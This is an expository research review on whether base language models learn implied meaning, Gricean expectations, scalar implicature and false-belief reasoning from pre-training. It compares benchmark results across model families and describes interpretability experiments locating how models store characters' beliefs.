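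The Mamba and RWKV results are evidence that imitation also works outside transformers, as is the sentiment unit that Radford and colleagues found in a recurrent network. They are much weaker evidence on whether depth is necessary, because both designs also stack layers. They also can't show whether these designs would learn to infer a speaker's meaning or a character's beliefs, because each model was trained with only roughly 2 × 10^18 FLOPs, less than a hundred-thousandth of GPT-3's compute. The models had at most 169 million parameters and trained on about 2 billion tokens.

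## Whether base models understand what a speaker means

To understand "I have to work" as a refusal of a party invitation, a reader has to infer something the speaker left out, whereas copying a surname takes only words already in the text. In Grice's account, listeners assume that speakers are cooperating. A remark about work would be an odd reply to the invitation unless the work affected whether the speaker could come, so listeners take it as a no. This implied meaning, called an implicature, isn't part of the literal meaning, because the speaker can withdraw it without contradiction by adding "but I'll come along afterwards."

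### Two endings for the same dialogue

A base model may not answer a direct question about what someone meant. To get around this, Ruis, Khan and colleagues (2022), in *The Goldilocks of Pragmatic Understanding*, gave models a short text with two possible endings. In the text, Esther invites Juan to her party and he says he has to work. It then ends either "which means no" or "which means yes". A model passes if it gives the version ending in "no" a higher probability.

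The versions differ only in their last word, so the test compares the probabilities of "no" and "yes" as that word. Suppose a model gives "no" a probability of 3% and "yes" 1%, with the rest spread over words such as "that" and "he". The model passes, although it would rarely write "no".

Ruis and colleagues took their dialogues from a collection that George and Mamidi published in 2020. It had 718 replies that implied yes or no. Ruis's team used 600 for the test and kept 118 as worked examples for prompts. Small changes in wording can affect a model's score, so they put every dialogue into six templates. Three were ordinary sentences, and three used labels such as "Question", "response" and "meaning". Twenty people also took the test, with five judging each item, and averaged 86.2%.

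### GPT-3's result and what the examples taught

With no examples in the prompt, GPT-3 scored 57.7%. Random guessing would score 50%, but a model that always chose the same word would probably do a little better. With five examples, the chatbot BlenderBot scored 53.3% and the instruction-tuned model T0 scored 47.0%, and the template made almost no difference to either. These two scores add up to about 100%, as they would if one model always answered yes and the other always answered no. If so, GPT-3 scored only about four points higher than a model that ignored the dialogue.

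Five examples raised GPT-3's accuracy to 68.7%, but they may not have taught it anything about implicature. A base model could assign a higher probability to "yes" than to "no" after "which means" regardless of the dialogue, and this bias would hide a real but smaller effect of Juan's reply. Examples can correct the bias. One instruction-tuned Cohere model rose from 60.2% to 72.8% after a single example, which is hardly enough to teach a model to infer implied meaning. Ruis and colleagues repeated the experiment with random answers attached to the examples, and accuracy didn't fall. They concluded that examples mainly show a model the format. However, they ran this check on two instruction-tuned models, so applying the conclusion to GPT-3 requires some extrapolation.

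Post-trained models did much better. An early instruction-tuned relative of GPT-3 scored 72.3% without examples, and GPT-4, in the 2023 revision of the study, scored 81.8%. Ruis and colleagues concluded that large-scale pre-training had not yet produced the ability on its own, but might at a much larger scale, which they put at 642 billion parameters for a model like GPT-3. Their claim that pre-training had not yet produced the ability was fair for GPT-3 without examples, but too strong for GPT-3 with examples, which scored 68.7%, well above what a model could score by always giving the same answer.

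### The same test on newer base models

Yu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *The Pragmatic Mind of Machines*, reran the test without examples on two newer families of base models, OLMo-2 and Qwen3. The last column of the table corrects for guessing. If a reader knows the answer to a share s of the items and guesses at random between two answers for the rest, accuracy is s + (1 − s)/2, so s = 2 × accuracy − 1.

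| Reader | Examples in prompt | Accuracy | Share known, if the rest are guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 175B | 0 | 57.7% | 15% |
| GPT-3 175B | 5 | 68.7% | 37% |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 0 | 63.8% | 28% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 0 | 67.3% | 35% |
| Qwen3 4B | 0 | 69.5% | 39% |
| OLMo-2 7B | 0 | 71.7% | 43% |
| OLMo-2 13B | 0 | 70.5% | 41% |
| OLMo-2 32B | 0 | 75.5% | 51% |
| Humans | 0 | 86.2% | 72% |

OLMo-2 7B beat GPT-3 by 14 points on this test with a twenty-fifth of the parameters. It trained on 4 trillion tokens, compared with GPT-3's 300 billion, but used about half as much training compute. Imitation can therefore take a model well above chance without post-training, and with far fewer parameters than the 2022 results suggested were needed.

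It is less clear how much the newer models have improved at implicature itself. Kou, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Entertain, then Cancel*, tested base models on half of the same dialogues, with four fixed examples in the prompt. OLMo-2 7B scored 69.8%, OLMo-3 7B scored 67.0%, and Qwen2.5 7B scored 66.7%. GPT-3 had scored 68.7% with five examples. The prompts differ, so the comparison is rough, but the 14-point lead seems to disappear once GPT-3 gets some examples. Much of the progress since 2020 may be in recognising what kind of ending fits the text. Even so, the newer models reach similar scores with 7 billion parameters, compared with GPT-3's 175 billion.

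Yu and colleagues describe a clear improvement with size. The three Qwen3 models, which share the same training data, fit that description, but OLMo-2 13B scored slightly below the 7B model despite training on a trillion more tokens. With 600 items, chance alone can move a score by nearly four points in either direction, so the ranking within the OLMo-2 family is uncertain. The scores don't appear to jump suddenly anywhere between 0.6 and 32 billion parameters.

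Newer models such as OLMo-2 and Qwen3 may have trained on the test dialogues, which have been public since 2020. GPT-3 dates from that year and is unlikely to have done so. Kou and colleagues warn that old test sets may have leaked into recent training data. A model that had memorised the answers should score far above 70%, so leakage probably doesn't explain the whole result, though it could account for a few points. OLMo's training text is open, so a researcher could search it for the dialogues.

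### What a yes-or-no test misses

Most implicatures convey more than a yes or no. In an example from Ruis and colleagues, someone asks to borrow a stapler and is told, "Here's the key to my office." The reply implies that they may use the stapler, that it is in the office and that the office is locked. A model could answer a yes-or-no version of this example correctly if it had learned only that people who hand over keys are being helpful.

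A model might not need the whole dialogue. Spinoso-Di Piano, Dankers and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Communicative Belief Updates in Large Language Models*, found that post-trained models often recognised an implied belief when the prompt left out the context or the speaker's words, presumably because many of the beliefs were plausible anyway. Ruis and colleagues looked for giveaway words in their own items and found none, so this is less of a worry for their test, but removing Esther's question or Juan's reply would test this more directly.

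Tidy dialogues may also be easier than real ones. Even strong post-trained models struggled to beat chance on 50 exchanges that Spinoso-Di Piano and colleagues took from recorded conversations. In one, a speaker's remark about being close to the golf course implies that they play golf near home. Ruis and colleagues had called their dialogues naturally occurring, but Spinoso-Di Piano and colleagues class two-line exchanges from the same collection as synthetic. Scores of about 70% therefore apply to short exchanges where someone has already picked out the reply that matters.

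A stricter test would also change the question so that the same reply means yes. *DRInQ* (2026) makes controlled changes to the context, and GPT-4o, a post-trained model, got 82% of its items right. The same comparison on base models would be more informative for this question.

### Explaining why someone chose those words

Yu and colleagues also built ALTPRAG, a test that doesn't depend on yes or no. Each item has two replies with the same basic content but different intent. In one item, a colleague asks on a Friday, "Are you going to the gym?" The replies are "Yes, I've been slacking off lately and need to catch up" and "Do I ever do anything else on a Friday?" Both mean yes, but the first is frank and a little self-critical, while the second is a joke between people who know each other. The model has to write a paragraph explaining what the speaker intended by one reply and why someone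 might prefer it to the other.

GPT-4o wrote the replies and a reference explanation for each, starting from scenarios in earlier tests. Three of the researchers checked all 1,298 items and kept the 650 that all three approved. They then included each item twice, with the replies in opposite orders, so the test's 1,300 items contain only 650 distinct dialogues. Another OpenAI model, GPT-4.1, scored each explanation from 1 to 10 by comparing it with the reference.

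Base models with 7 or 8 billion parameters averaged about 6. Models given both instruction tuning and preference tuning generally scored 8 or more. Qwen3 1.7B, which trained on 36 trillion tokens, scored 6.48, slightly more than OLMo-2 7B at 6.13.

Answers can earn partial credit, so a score of 6 doesn't mean that a model was right 60% of the time. In one item, Callie arrives two hours late for Jason's dinner party, and he says he is glad she could fit them into her busy schedule. She replies that it's a good thing she's fashionably late. OLMo-2 7B explained her reply as gratitude for Jason's patience, which misses both his sarcasm and her attempt to joke her way out of trouble. GPT-4.1 scored this explanation 5 because it also mentioned a light-hearted tone.

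Yu and colleagues then had GPT-4.1 choose between explanations from different stages of training. The table gives the percentage of comparisons that the base model won.

| Model | Base against instruction-tuned | Base against preference-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2 7B | 26.9% | 10.8% |
| OLMo-2 13B | 27.6% | 10.9% |
| OLMo-2 32B | 56.7% | 14.2% |
| OLMoE (7B, 1B active) | 32.4% | 19.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 26.3% | 16.4% |
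| Llama 3.1 70B | 38.7% | 11.0% |

OLMo-2 32B was the only model whose base version beat its instruction-tuned version. Llama's base version also came closer to its instruction-tuned version at 70B than at 8B. Larger base models may already write explanations about as good as the example responses used for instruction tuning. Preference tuning still gave a large advantage at every size.

That advantage is hard to interpret, because the scores depend on clear writing as well as correct inferences. A base model can understand Callie's joke but go off topic before explaining it. GPT-4.1 may also give higher scores to explanations that resemble those of GPT-4o, which wrote the references. Two human annotators checked samples of 50 and mostly agreed with GPT-4.1's scores, so the scores aren't arbitrary, but people may also prefer well-organised answers.

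Two other choices probably helped the base models. Yu and colleagues call their prompts zero-shot, but they used a template called URIAL, which contains worked examples of an assistant's answers, though not of this task. They also excluded from the averages any answers that GPT-4.1 marked as invalid, and base models produce more of those. The score of 6 therefore describes what a base model can do when the prompt includes example answers and its invalid answers are excluded.

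### Expecting people to be relevant, informative and polite

Another way to test whether a model understands a speaker's intent is to compare the probabilities it assigns to different replies. *Are BabyLMs Deaf to Gricean Maxims?* (Askari, Zarrieß and colleagues, 2025) pairs replies that follow Grice's rules of conversation with replies that break them. For example, "With milk" and "In a cup" could both be true answers to "How do you prefer your tea?", but only "With milk" tells the asker what they wanted to know. A model passes if it gives the reply that follows the rules a higher average probability per token.

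The test has 2,250 items, most of which GPT-4 wrote for the study and the researchers edited. A small GPT-2-style model scored 65% when trained on fewer than 10 million tokens and 70% when trained on up to 100 million. OLMo-1B, a base model with a billion parameters, scored 79% after training on 3 trillion tokens. It came out in 2024, before the new items were written, so its score on them can't come from having seen them in training.

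Eight children aged about six or seven scored 86% on the original 25 items in 1996. They had to point out the silly answer, whereas OLMo-1B had to predict the sensible one, so the comparison is loose. The model did better than the children at judging how much information a reply should contain, and worse on relevance, truthfulness and politeness.

Politeness was its weakest area, at 67%, while the small GPT-2 model with the least training data had scored 80%. The low score may reflect a problem with the test more than with the model. In one item, the question is "Do you like my dress?", and "It's pretty" is counted as right and "I hate it" as wrong. Plenty of people in novels and on the internet say "I hate it", so a model trained to imitate them should predict that reply fairly often, even if it can recognize that the reply is rude.

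### When "some" means "not all"

A person who says "Some boys play" generally means that not all of them do, since otherwise they would have said "all". Kou and colleagues measured how often a model drew this implicature when the prompt asked what the speaker believed. They did the same for "or", which often implies "not both".

| Base model | "Some" read as "not all" | "Or" read as "not both" | Indirect yes-or-no replies correct |
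|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3 7B | 75.6% | 74.7% | 67.0% |
| OLMo-2 7B | 43.6% | 31.3% | 69.8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 41.0% | 7.1% | 66.7% |

The three models did about equally well on replies such as "I have to work", but differed greatly on "or". A single score for understanding speakers would hide this. "Some" is logically compatible with "all", so the literal readings aren't mistakes, and the table shows how models tend to interpret these words more than how competent they are.

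Post-training can weaken this kind of inference. OLMo-3's rate of reading "some" as "not all" fell from 75.6% in the base model to 32.1% after its final stage of training for reasoning, while its score on indirect replies rose from 67.0% to 74.7%. Researchers who tested only the finished model could wrongly conclude that imitation had never taught it what people usually mean by "some".

Results also depend on how understanding is measured. Cho (2026), in *Evaluating Pragmatic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tested whether models infer from "The movie is good" that it isn't excellent. One method compared the probabilities of "The movie is not excellent" and "The movie is excellent" as the next sentence, and the other asked the model which one followed. The two methods' results correlated only weakly, and Qwen2 models did very badly by the first and sometimes almost perfectly by the second.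 These were instruction-tuned models, but the first method should have the same problem with base models, because people, like the Gricean speakers in Merrill and colleagues' proofs, may not bother to state what they have just implied. The "which means" test avoids this by putting the implied meaning where a writer might plausibly state it.

### Speakers' meanings and characters' beliefs

The widest comparison so far covers 48 open models from seven families, both base and post-trained. Tsvilodub, Klumpp and colleagues (2026), in *On Emergent Social World Models*, scored them by probability on 16 sets of items about what speakers mean, including the yes-or-no dialogues, and 22 about beliefs, emotions and other mental states. Post-trained models did better than base models on the whole, but size made more difference. In their statistical model, the estimated effect was 0.11 for post-training,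 0.26 for moving from small models (up to 8 billion parameters) to medium ones, and 0.20 for moving from medium to large (over 32 billion).

Models that did well on one kind of test tended to do well on the other, with a correlation of 0.68. To find out whether the two abilities depend on the same parts of a model, Tsvilodub and colleagues searched 20 of the models for units that responded differently to stories about mental states than to similar stories without them. When they set these units, at most 1% of the network, to zero, accuracy fell on both kinds of test. The drop was slightly larger than when they removed units that didn't distinguish the stories.

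The result came mainly from units identified using stories about false beliefs and economic games. Units identified using stories about communicative intent had no more effect than the comparison units, although they were the obvious candidates. Removing the belief-related units also made the models worse at tracking moving objects, so the two abilities may partly share a general skill at keeping track of where people and things are.

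## Whether base models track what a character believes

A reader can work out that Juan is declining Esther's invitation without supposing he is wrong about anything. Predicting what a mistaken person will do is harder, because the reader has to separate that person's belief from the facts. False-belief tasks, such as the story of Anna's keys, test this ability. In Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner's 1983 version, a boy called Maxi leaves chocolate in a blue cupboard, and his mother moves it to a green one while he is out. When asked where Maxi would look, none of the children aged three to four pointed to the blue cupboard, compared with 57% of those aged four to six and 86% of those aged six to nine.

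### One story in four versions

Three studies from 2026 tested language models on the same 192 short passages. The passages come from *Do Large Language Models know what humans know?* (2022), which used newly written stories so that GPT-3 could not have seen them in training. In one story, David and Marta bring home wine for a party. David puts it in the garage, and Marta later moves it to the fridge. In one version, David is out buying snacks when she moves it; in the other, he watches her and goes out afterwards. He then comes home wanting to serve the wine, and the passage stops just before the name of a place.

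| What David saw | Last words of the passage | Right next word |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (false belief) | "David thinks the wine is in the" | garage |
| Nothing (false belief) | "David goes to get the wine from the" | garage |
| The move (true belief) | "David thinks the wine is in the" | fridge |
| The move (true belief) | "David goes to get the wine from the" | fridge |

The researchers compare the probabilities a model gives to "garage" and "fridge", much as Ruis and colleagues compared "yes" and "no". Each of the twelve stories has these four versions, and each version has four forms that vary which place the text mentions first and which it mentions last.

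A model that always picks the last place mentioned will score 50%. So will a model that always picks the object's real location, because it will get every true-belief passage right and every false-belief passage wrong. A model that always picks the old location will also score 50%, but it would score 100% on a test that included only false-belief passages.

### Kosinski's claim and Ullman's alterations

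The dispute about language models began with Kosinski (2023), *Theory of Mind May Have Spontaneously Emerged in Large Language Models*. In psychology, "theory of mind" is the ability to attribute beliefs, wants and other mental states to people. Kosinski gave models 40 false-belief tasks. Models from before 2020 solved almost none, the first version of GPT-3 solved about 40%, and a version from January 2022 solved 70%, about as many as six-year-olds. Kosinski thought the ability might have arisen from language modelling without anyone aiming for it.

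Ullman (2023), in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, replied by changing details of Kosinski's stories. In one story, Sam finds a bag of popcorn that she can't see into and reads its label, which says "chocolate". GPT-3.5 gave "chocolate" a 99% probability as what she believes is in the bag, which is correct. Ullman then gave Sam reasons not to believe the label, but GPT-3.5 hardly changed its answer. It gave "chocolate" 95% when the bag was transparent, 98% when Sam couldn't read, 97% when a friend she trusted had told her about the popcorn, and 87% when she had filled the bag and written the label herself.

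The answers also depended on trivial features of the prompt. When the transparent-bag story ended with "She loves eating", GPT-3.5 favored "popcorn" by 58% to 36%. Adding a space earlier in the prompt reversed the result.

Ullman argues that failures like these should outweigh a high average score. A machine that knows 5 × 5 but can't work out 213 × 261 has probably memorised some products instead of learning to multiply. This is a fair point about robustness, but a model can fail an altered story for reasons that have little to do with beliefs. Pi, Vadaparty and Bergen (2024), in *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, changed the transparent-container story in small steps. Their results suggest that models often fail to infer that someone who sees a transparent container will recognise what is in it. A model that misses this inference might still reason correctly about Sam's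 belief if the story explicitly said that she saw the popcorn.

Kosinski later made the test much stricter. In the final version, *Evaluating large language models in theory of mind tasks* (2024), each task has a false-belief story, three true-belief controls and a reversed version of each. A model has to get all eight right, and guessing between two answers would do that in at most one of 256 tasks. Models older than November 2022 now solved no tasks, while GPT-3.5 solved 20% and GPT-4 solved 75%. Every model that solved any tasks under the stricter rule had gone through post-training.

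### Forty-one open models

Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, ran the 192 passages on 41 open models from five families, about half of them base models. They first tested which models were sensitive to what the character knows. A model counts as sensitive if the odds it gives to the garage over the fridge fall reliably when David has watched the move. A sensitive model can still give wrong answers. If the odds fall from 8:1 to 2:1, for example, the model still rates the garage as more likely.

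By this measure, 14 of the 41 models (34%) were sensitive, all in the right direction. The models averaged 56.4% accuracy, and the best reached 74.5%. These were versions of OLMo 2 13B, including the base model, so post-training wasn't necessary for the highest scores in this sample. The 613 people who took the same test, reading one passage each, averaged 82.7%.

Accuracy rose by about 8 percentage points for each tenfold increase in parameters. After controlling for size, neither the number of training tokens nor instruction tuning made a significant difference. One exception to the trend was OLMo 2 13B, which scored higher than the 32B version. Trott and colleagues also tested seven more models through an online service, most with about 70 billion parameters. All seven were sensitive to what the character knew, but the best scored 73.4%, so greater size alone didn't bring the models up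 to human accuracy.

### When the ability appears during training

*Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models* (Rivière, Jones and Trott, 2026) tested checkpoints from two model families to see when in training the models improved, which a comparison of finished models can't show. The Pythia models had between 14 million and 12 billion parameters and trained on about 300 billion tokens. The OLMo 2 models had 1, 7 and 13 billion parameters and trained on roughly 4 to 5 trillion tokens.

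Pythia models of every size stayed at chance, and so did the smallest OLMo 2 model, even though it trained on 4 trillion tokens. Only the 7B and 13B OLMo 2 models improved, and only late in training. So neither a large model nor a large amount of text was enough on its own. The two families also trained on different text, which complicates the comparison. But Pythia 12B and OLMo 2 13B are nearly the same size, and the OLMo model trained on about 17 times as much text, so the amount of text is an obvious possible explanation for the difference.

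*Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models* (Kouwenhoven, van der Meer and van Duijn, 2026) reports that OLMo 2 7B scored over 80% on a broad grammar test within 25 billion training tokens, but needed at least 300 billion to settle above chance on the false-belief passages. Pythia's training ended at about 300 billion tokens. Its larger models might have improved with more text, but no one can tell from these checkpoints.

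Rivière and colleagues also asked the models plain questions about the same stories, such as where the object was at the start and at the end. OLMo 2 13B generally improved on these before it improved on questions about beliefs, and ended with higher scores on them. A model that works out who believes what from a record of events should learn in this order, but so should a model that finds the plain questions easier, so the order is only mild support for belief tracking.

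### How "thinks" changes the answers

The two wordings of the last sentence have the same correct answer, but models' accuracy differs greatly between them. Averaged over all the checkpoints of OLMo 2 13B, accuracy on false beliefs was 68% with "thinks" and 30% with "goes to get". When David had watched the move, so his belief was true, the effect reversed, with 50% for "thinks" and 78% for "goes to get". The 7B model showed the same pattern. In these averages, base models beat chance on false beliefs only when the sentence used "thinks".

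Averages over a whole training run include many early checkpoints that could hardly do the task. Rivière and colleagues note that the 13B model ended slightly above chance on false beliefs with "goes to get". Kouwenhoven and colleagues report accuracies at the last pre-training checkpoint and include a 32B model. The table converts their accuracies into how often each model chose the object's old location. A perfect model would choose it 100% of the time when David was away and 0% when he watched.

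| OLMo 2 model | "Thinks", David away | "Thinks", David watched | "Goes to get", David away | "Goes to get", David watched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 29% | 25% | 25% | 23% |
| 7B | 56% | 31% | 4% | 0% |
| 13B | 94% | 81% | 54% | 10% |
| 32B | 98% | 65% | 83% | 25% |

With "thinks", the 13B model chose the garage in 94% of the false-belief stories, but also in 81% of the passages where David had watched Marta empty it. What David saw changed its choices by only 13 percentage points. A researcher who used only the false-belief stories with "thinks" would miss this and conclude that the model passes easily. With "goes to get", the model's false-belief score was only 54%, but what David saw changed its choices by 44 points.

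The 32B model did better still. With the wording "goes to get", it chose the old location 83% of the time when David was away and 25% when he watched, a difference of 58 points. People's 82.7% accuracy, averaged over both wordings, corresponds to a difference of about 65 points. So at least some base models can handle false beliefs even when the question doesn't use the word "thinks".

These percentages are rough because each comes from 48 passages based on just twelve stories. The two studies' results also differ on which OLMo 2 model is best. Averaged over the four conditions here, the 32B model scored 73% and the 13B model 64%, whereas Trott and colleagues found that the 13B model scored higher. This may be because they tested the finished models and calculated the probability of a word slightly differently.

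The wider pattern extends beyond OLMo 2. Kouwenhoven and colleagues tested 17 models from six families, with up to 70 billion parameters, and found that larger models did much better on false beliefs and worse on true ones. For the models with public training data, they also checked whether the passages had leaked into it. The web crawl behind that data included seven links to the online archive that holds the passages, but the crawler hadn't saved any of the passages. The models could still have learned from the many retellings of older false-belief tasks, which have a very similar plot.

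Ordinary usage probably explains much of the effect of "thinks". Someone who is sure that Bo went to the store would normally say "Alex knows that Bo went to the store". "Alex thinks that Bo went to the store" suggests that the speaker doubts it or knows it is false. A model trained to imitate people should pick up this association. Trott and colleagues found that people also chose the old location more often after "thinks", and that the size of this effect in people was close to the middle of the range for models. But what David saw affected people more than it affected any of the models.

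Kouwenhoven and colleagues then looked for the effect inside OLMo 2 7B Instruct. They took pairs of passages that differed only in the last sentence and subtracted the network's internal activity for "goes to get" from its activity for "thinks". They call the average difference the think vector. They calculated the vector for each story from the other eleven stories, to keep the story's own details out of it.

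They added or subtracted this vector in the middle layers while the model read a passage. Adding it to "goes to get" passages pushed the answers towards the old location, which raised accuracy on false beliefs and lowered it on true ones. Subtracting it from "thinks" passages raised accuracy on true beliefs and lowered it on false ones. The vector's direction therefore helps cause the answers, whether or not David saw the move.

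The experiment used a post-trained model, although the effect of "thinks" on the answers had already appeared during pre-training. The two endings also differ in more than the verb, since one continues "is in the" and the other "from the", so the vector may reflect this grammatical difference as well as the meaning of "thinks".

### Asking about the other character

Marta moved the wine, so she knows where it is in every version of the story. Rivière and colleagues changed only the name in the last sentence, so that it read "Marta thinks the wine is in the" or "Marta goes to get the wine from the". The right answer is then always "fridge", and a model that tracks each character separately should easily get it right.

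OLMo 2 13B wrongly chose the object's old location for Marta when the question said "thinks". In the analysis, that wording multiplied the odds of the old location over the new one by about nine. David's absence also multiplied them by about two and a half, although Marta's knowledge doesn't depend on where David was. The model seems to have partly attributed David's ignorance to her. Of the other models, only the tiny Pythia 14M made the same kind of error with "thinks". Other weak models may answer correctly about Marta only because they tend to choose the object's real location for every character.

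Ullman had tried something similar with GPT-3.5, in a story where Mark moves a cat from a basket to a box while John is out. The model assigned "basket" a probability of 99% after "Mark thinks that the cat is in the", but only 54% after "Mark will look for the cat in the". The story is confusing because it says that neither man knows what happened while they were away. Rivière and colleagues avoided this problem but got a similar result.

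The word "thinks" may shift the model's answer for a legitimate reason. A writer who has just described Marta putting the wine in the fridge has little reason to add that she thinks it is there. The sentence would make more sense if she were about to turn out wrong, and a model that imitates writers well might predict this. This explanation doesn't account for why David's absence also shifts the answer.

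OLMo 2 13B was also inconsistent on questions about who did what. It usually identified who had moved the object, but when asked who had put it in its first location, it again favoured the second character, even when the two questions were worded as similarly as possible. So the model could often predict that David would look in the garage, while giving a higher probability to Marta as the person who had put the wine there.

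### A shallow cue or partial belief tracking

The models may have learned a cue. Stories in which someone moves an object usually end with a character looking in the wrong place, and "thinks" often introduces a mistaken belief, so the old location is a likely answer. This would explain why OLMo 2 13B chose the garage so often when David had watched the move, and why it was wrong about Marta.

The other reading is that larger models do keep some track of what David knows, but the wording of the question strongly biases their answers. The best evidence is that the answers change with what David saw even when the last sentence stays the same. When the question says "goes to get", that change is nearly as large in the 32B model as in people. Kouwenhoven and colleagues also caution that their results don't rule out genuine reasoning about beliefs, because a learned bias could interfere with it.

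The second reading fits the 32B model better, but the model could still be relying on a subtler cue in the passages. David "watches" in one version and is "gone" in the other, and a model could learn to associate those words with the new and old locations without representing what he believes. A better test would vary whether and how David finds out about the move. For example, Marta could leave him a note, or he could be in the room but asleep. Asking the model whether David knows about the move would show whether it missed the inference that Pi and colleagues identified, or made it but failed to use it. Kouwenhoven and colleagues suggest trying other verbs, such as "believes" and "assumes", and training models on text without the classic false-belief stories.

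Pang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Do large language models have a theory of mind?*, draw a related recommendation from research on animals, where scientists combine several kinds of evidence to gradually rule out simpler explanations such as learned associations.

A real model of other minds should also work in unfamiliar settings. *GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind* (Muchovej, Royka and colleagues, 2026) tests this with two tasks that share the same logic. In the first, a character stands beside a box, with a basket about 50 steps away. The character likes some fruits and has beliefs about which fruit is in each container, and the model has to predict which container the character will open. The second task replaces the containers with two film screenings, one in 5 minutes and one in 90, and the fruits with film genres. Waiting time takes the place of walking distance, and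 the correct choices in the two tasks correspond exactly.

GPT-4o's predictions in the first task agreed best with a formal model that combined beliefs, desires and costs, but its predictions in the two tasks had a correlation of only 0.48. The correlation was 0.78 when it had to infer beliefs from actions and 0.18 when it had to infer desires. This suggests that some of its reasoning about beliefs carried over between the tasks, but very little of its reasoning about desires did. GPT-4o is a post-trained model and Muchovej and colleagues ran the tests in November 2024, so the figures don't apply to base models or to current systems, though the method could be used on either. A more direct way to distinguish the two readings is to look inside a network for a record of David's belief that is separate from its record of where the wine is.

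### Post-trained models on newer tests

The older tests are now largely too easy for current post-trained models. GPT-4 matched or exceeded people on false beliefs in *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans* (2024), which had 1,907 human participants. *CogToM* (Tong, Yue and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 post-trained models on 46 kinds of task. Llama 2 models from 2023 scored about 45% to 55% overall, while GPT-5.1 and Qwen3-Max scored over 80%. Scores were close to the ceiling on most questions of the kinds used in earlier benchmarks. Questions about what one character thinks another believes were harder, and the median score across all the models was about 20% on tasks about what someone else can perceive.

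A model can answer a question about a character's belief correctly and still be mistaken about who knows what. *OmniToM* (Bawatneh, Sapkota and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which Bob leaves the room and Alice moves a ball from a box to a basket. A model can correctly say that Bob will look in the box, yet be wrong about where Bob thinks Alice believes the ball is. Bawatneh and colleagues therefore asked models to list the beliefs of every character in a story. The best model scored 61.63% on a measure that penalises both missing and invented beliefs. Models were better at labelling beliefs that were already listed, with up to 85.95% accuracy, but they had trouble identifying which characters had access to a piece of information.

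The most recent test also corrects a flaw in questions about nested beliefs. If David and Marta watch the wine move together, a model can say where David thinks Marta thinks the wine is by remembering only that event. *Beyond Belief Nesting* (You, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that only 2.5% of the four-level questions in an earlier benchmark needed a separate event for each level. The paper introduces HopToM, a test in which every main question needs a separate event for each level, and reports results for four recent models. The table shows their accuracy when they answered without writing out any reasoning.

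| Model | One character's belief | Four nested beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 92.0% | 32.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 72.5% | 17.0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 69.5% | 16.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 60.0% | 14.5% |

Human participants also did badly on the questions with four nested beliefs, getting 6.7% right, though they couldn't reread the stories. The models' errors on a single character's belief are more surprising, but most disappeared when the models could reason in writing first, which raised average accuracy on the narrative versions of those questions to about 90%. With their built-in reasoning switched on, the four models also averaged 60.5% on the questions with four nested beliefs, three times their average without it.

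## How a model stores a character's belief apart from the facts

Suppose a model reads "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red." It should then complete "Anna thinks the cup is" with "blue" and "In fact the cup is" with "red". To do this, it has to keep both colours available and pick the right one each time. Its answers alone can't show how it manages that, so researchers change part of the network's internal state and see which answers change. Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, found a value slot that holds a colour without marking it as Anna's belief or the truth, and a router at the end of the question that selects belief or reality.

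### Copying a slice of one story into another

Steele and colleagues searched the vector at a single token for a small set of directions, typically eight out of thousands, that controls the answer. They kept the network's parameters fixed and adjusted only the choice of directions, until copying the vector's values along those directions from one story into another changed the answer as often as possible. They then tested the directions on new stories.

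For example, Anna believes the cup is blue in one story and red in another. If copying the slice from the second story into the first changes the model's answer from "blue" to "red", the slice carries the colour.

The researchers then used a slice found with questions about belief to change answers about reality, and did the same in reverse. The slices worked 95% as well as on their own kind of question in Qwen2.5-14B, 89% as well in Mistral-7B and 87% as well in OLMo-2-7B. This suggests that a slice means only "blue", since one that meant "blue, according to Anna" shouldn't transfer so well. The rest of the vector does contain information about whether a colour is believed or real. In a post-trained Qwen model, a linear classifier could tell the two apart every time.

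To find the router, Steele and colleagues took a slice from a story about a different object in a third colour, such as the green bowl in the table, and copied it into the last token of the question.

| Question about the cup | Story the slice came from | Answer before | Answer after |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The cup is" | Someone believes a bowl is green | red | blue |
| "Anna thinks the cup is" | A bowl really is green | blue | red |

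In every test the model switched to the other colour from its own story, never to "green", so the slice must have changed which colour the model selected rather than carrying a colour itself. The belief and reality routers were also separate. Using one in place of the other usually had less than a fifth of the effect. In the post-trained Qwen2.5-7B, a router found with "believes" also worked with "reckons" and "is convinced", so the router doesn't depend on one verb.

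The slot and router results in the three model families come from base models, so imitation alone can produce both parts. The prompts included worked examples, because without them these models tended to repeat the colour mentioned last. The examples were worded differently from the test to keep the model from learning which clause to copy. Post-training doesn't seem to have changed the slot in Qwen2.5-7B, since the slots found in the base and post-trained versions matched about as closely as those found by repeated searches of the same model.

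### Beliefs that depend on what a character saw

"Anna believes the cup is blue" supplies the answer. In a harder test, the model has to infer the belief:

"Anna paints the cup blue. Ben paints the cup red. Carol sees Anna but not Ben. Carol thinks the cup is"

The right answer is "blue". The text mentions both colours, and the researchers varied the order of the painters, so always choosing the latest colour doesn't work. Changing which painter Carol saw flipped the model's answer in 99% of cases in Qwen2.5-7B, 98.5% in Qwen2.5-14B and 99.5% in Mistral-7B. When the story stated Carol's belief outright, adding a sentence about what she saw left the model's answer unchanged in at least 95% of cases.

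The models store a character's stated and inferred beliefs in much the same place. In the base models, a slice found using one kind of belief controlled the other kind 74–97% as well as it controlled the first.

Three models with about 7 billion parameters solved this test reliably without examples, and three with about 3 billion did not. Qwen2.5-3B scored 87%, but its accuracy differed by 28 percentage points depending on which painter came last. Pythia-2.8B mostly repeated the latest colour, and Falcon3-3B was unreliable in either order. Only the Qwen family had a model in each group, so differences in training text could explain part of the gap in results.

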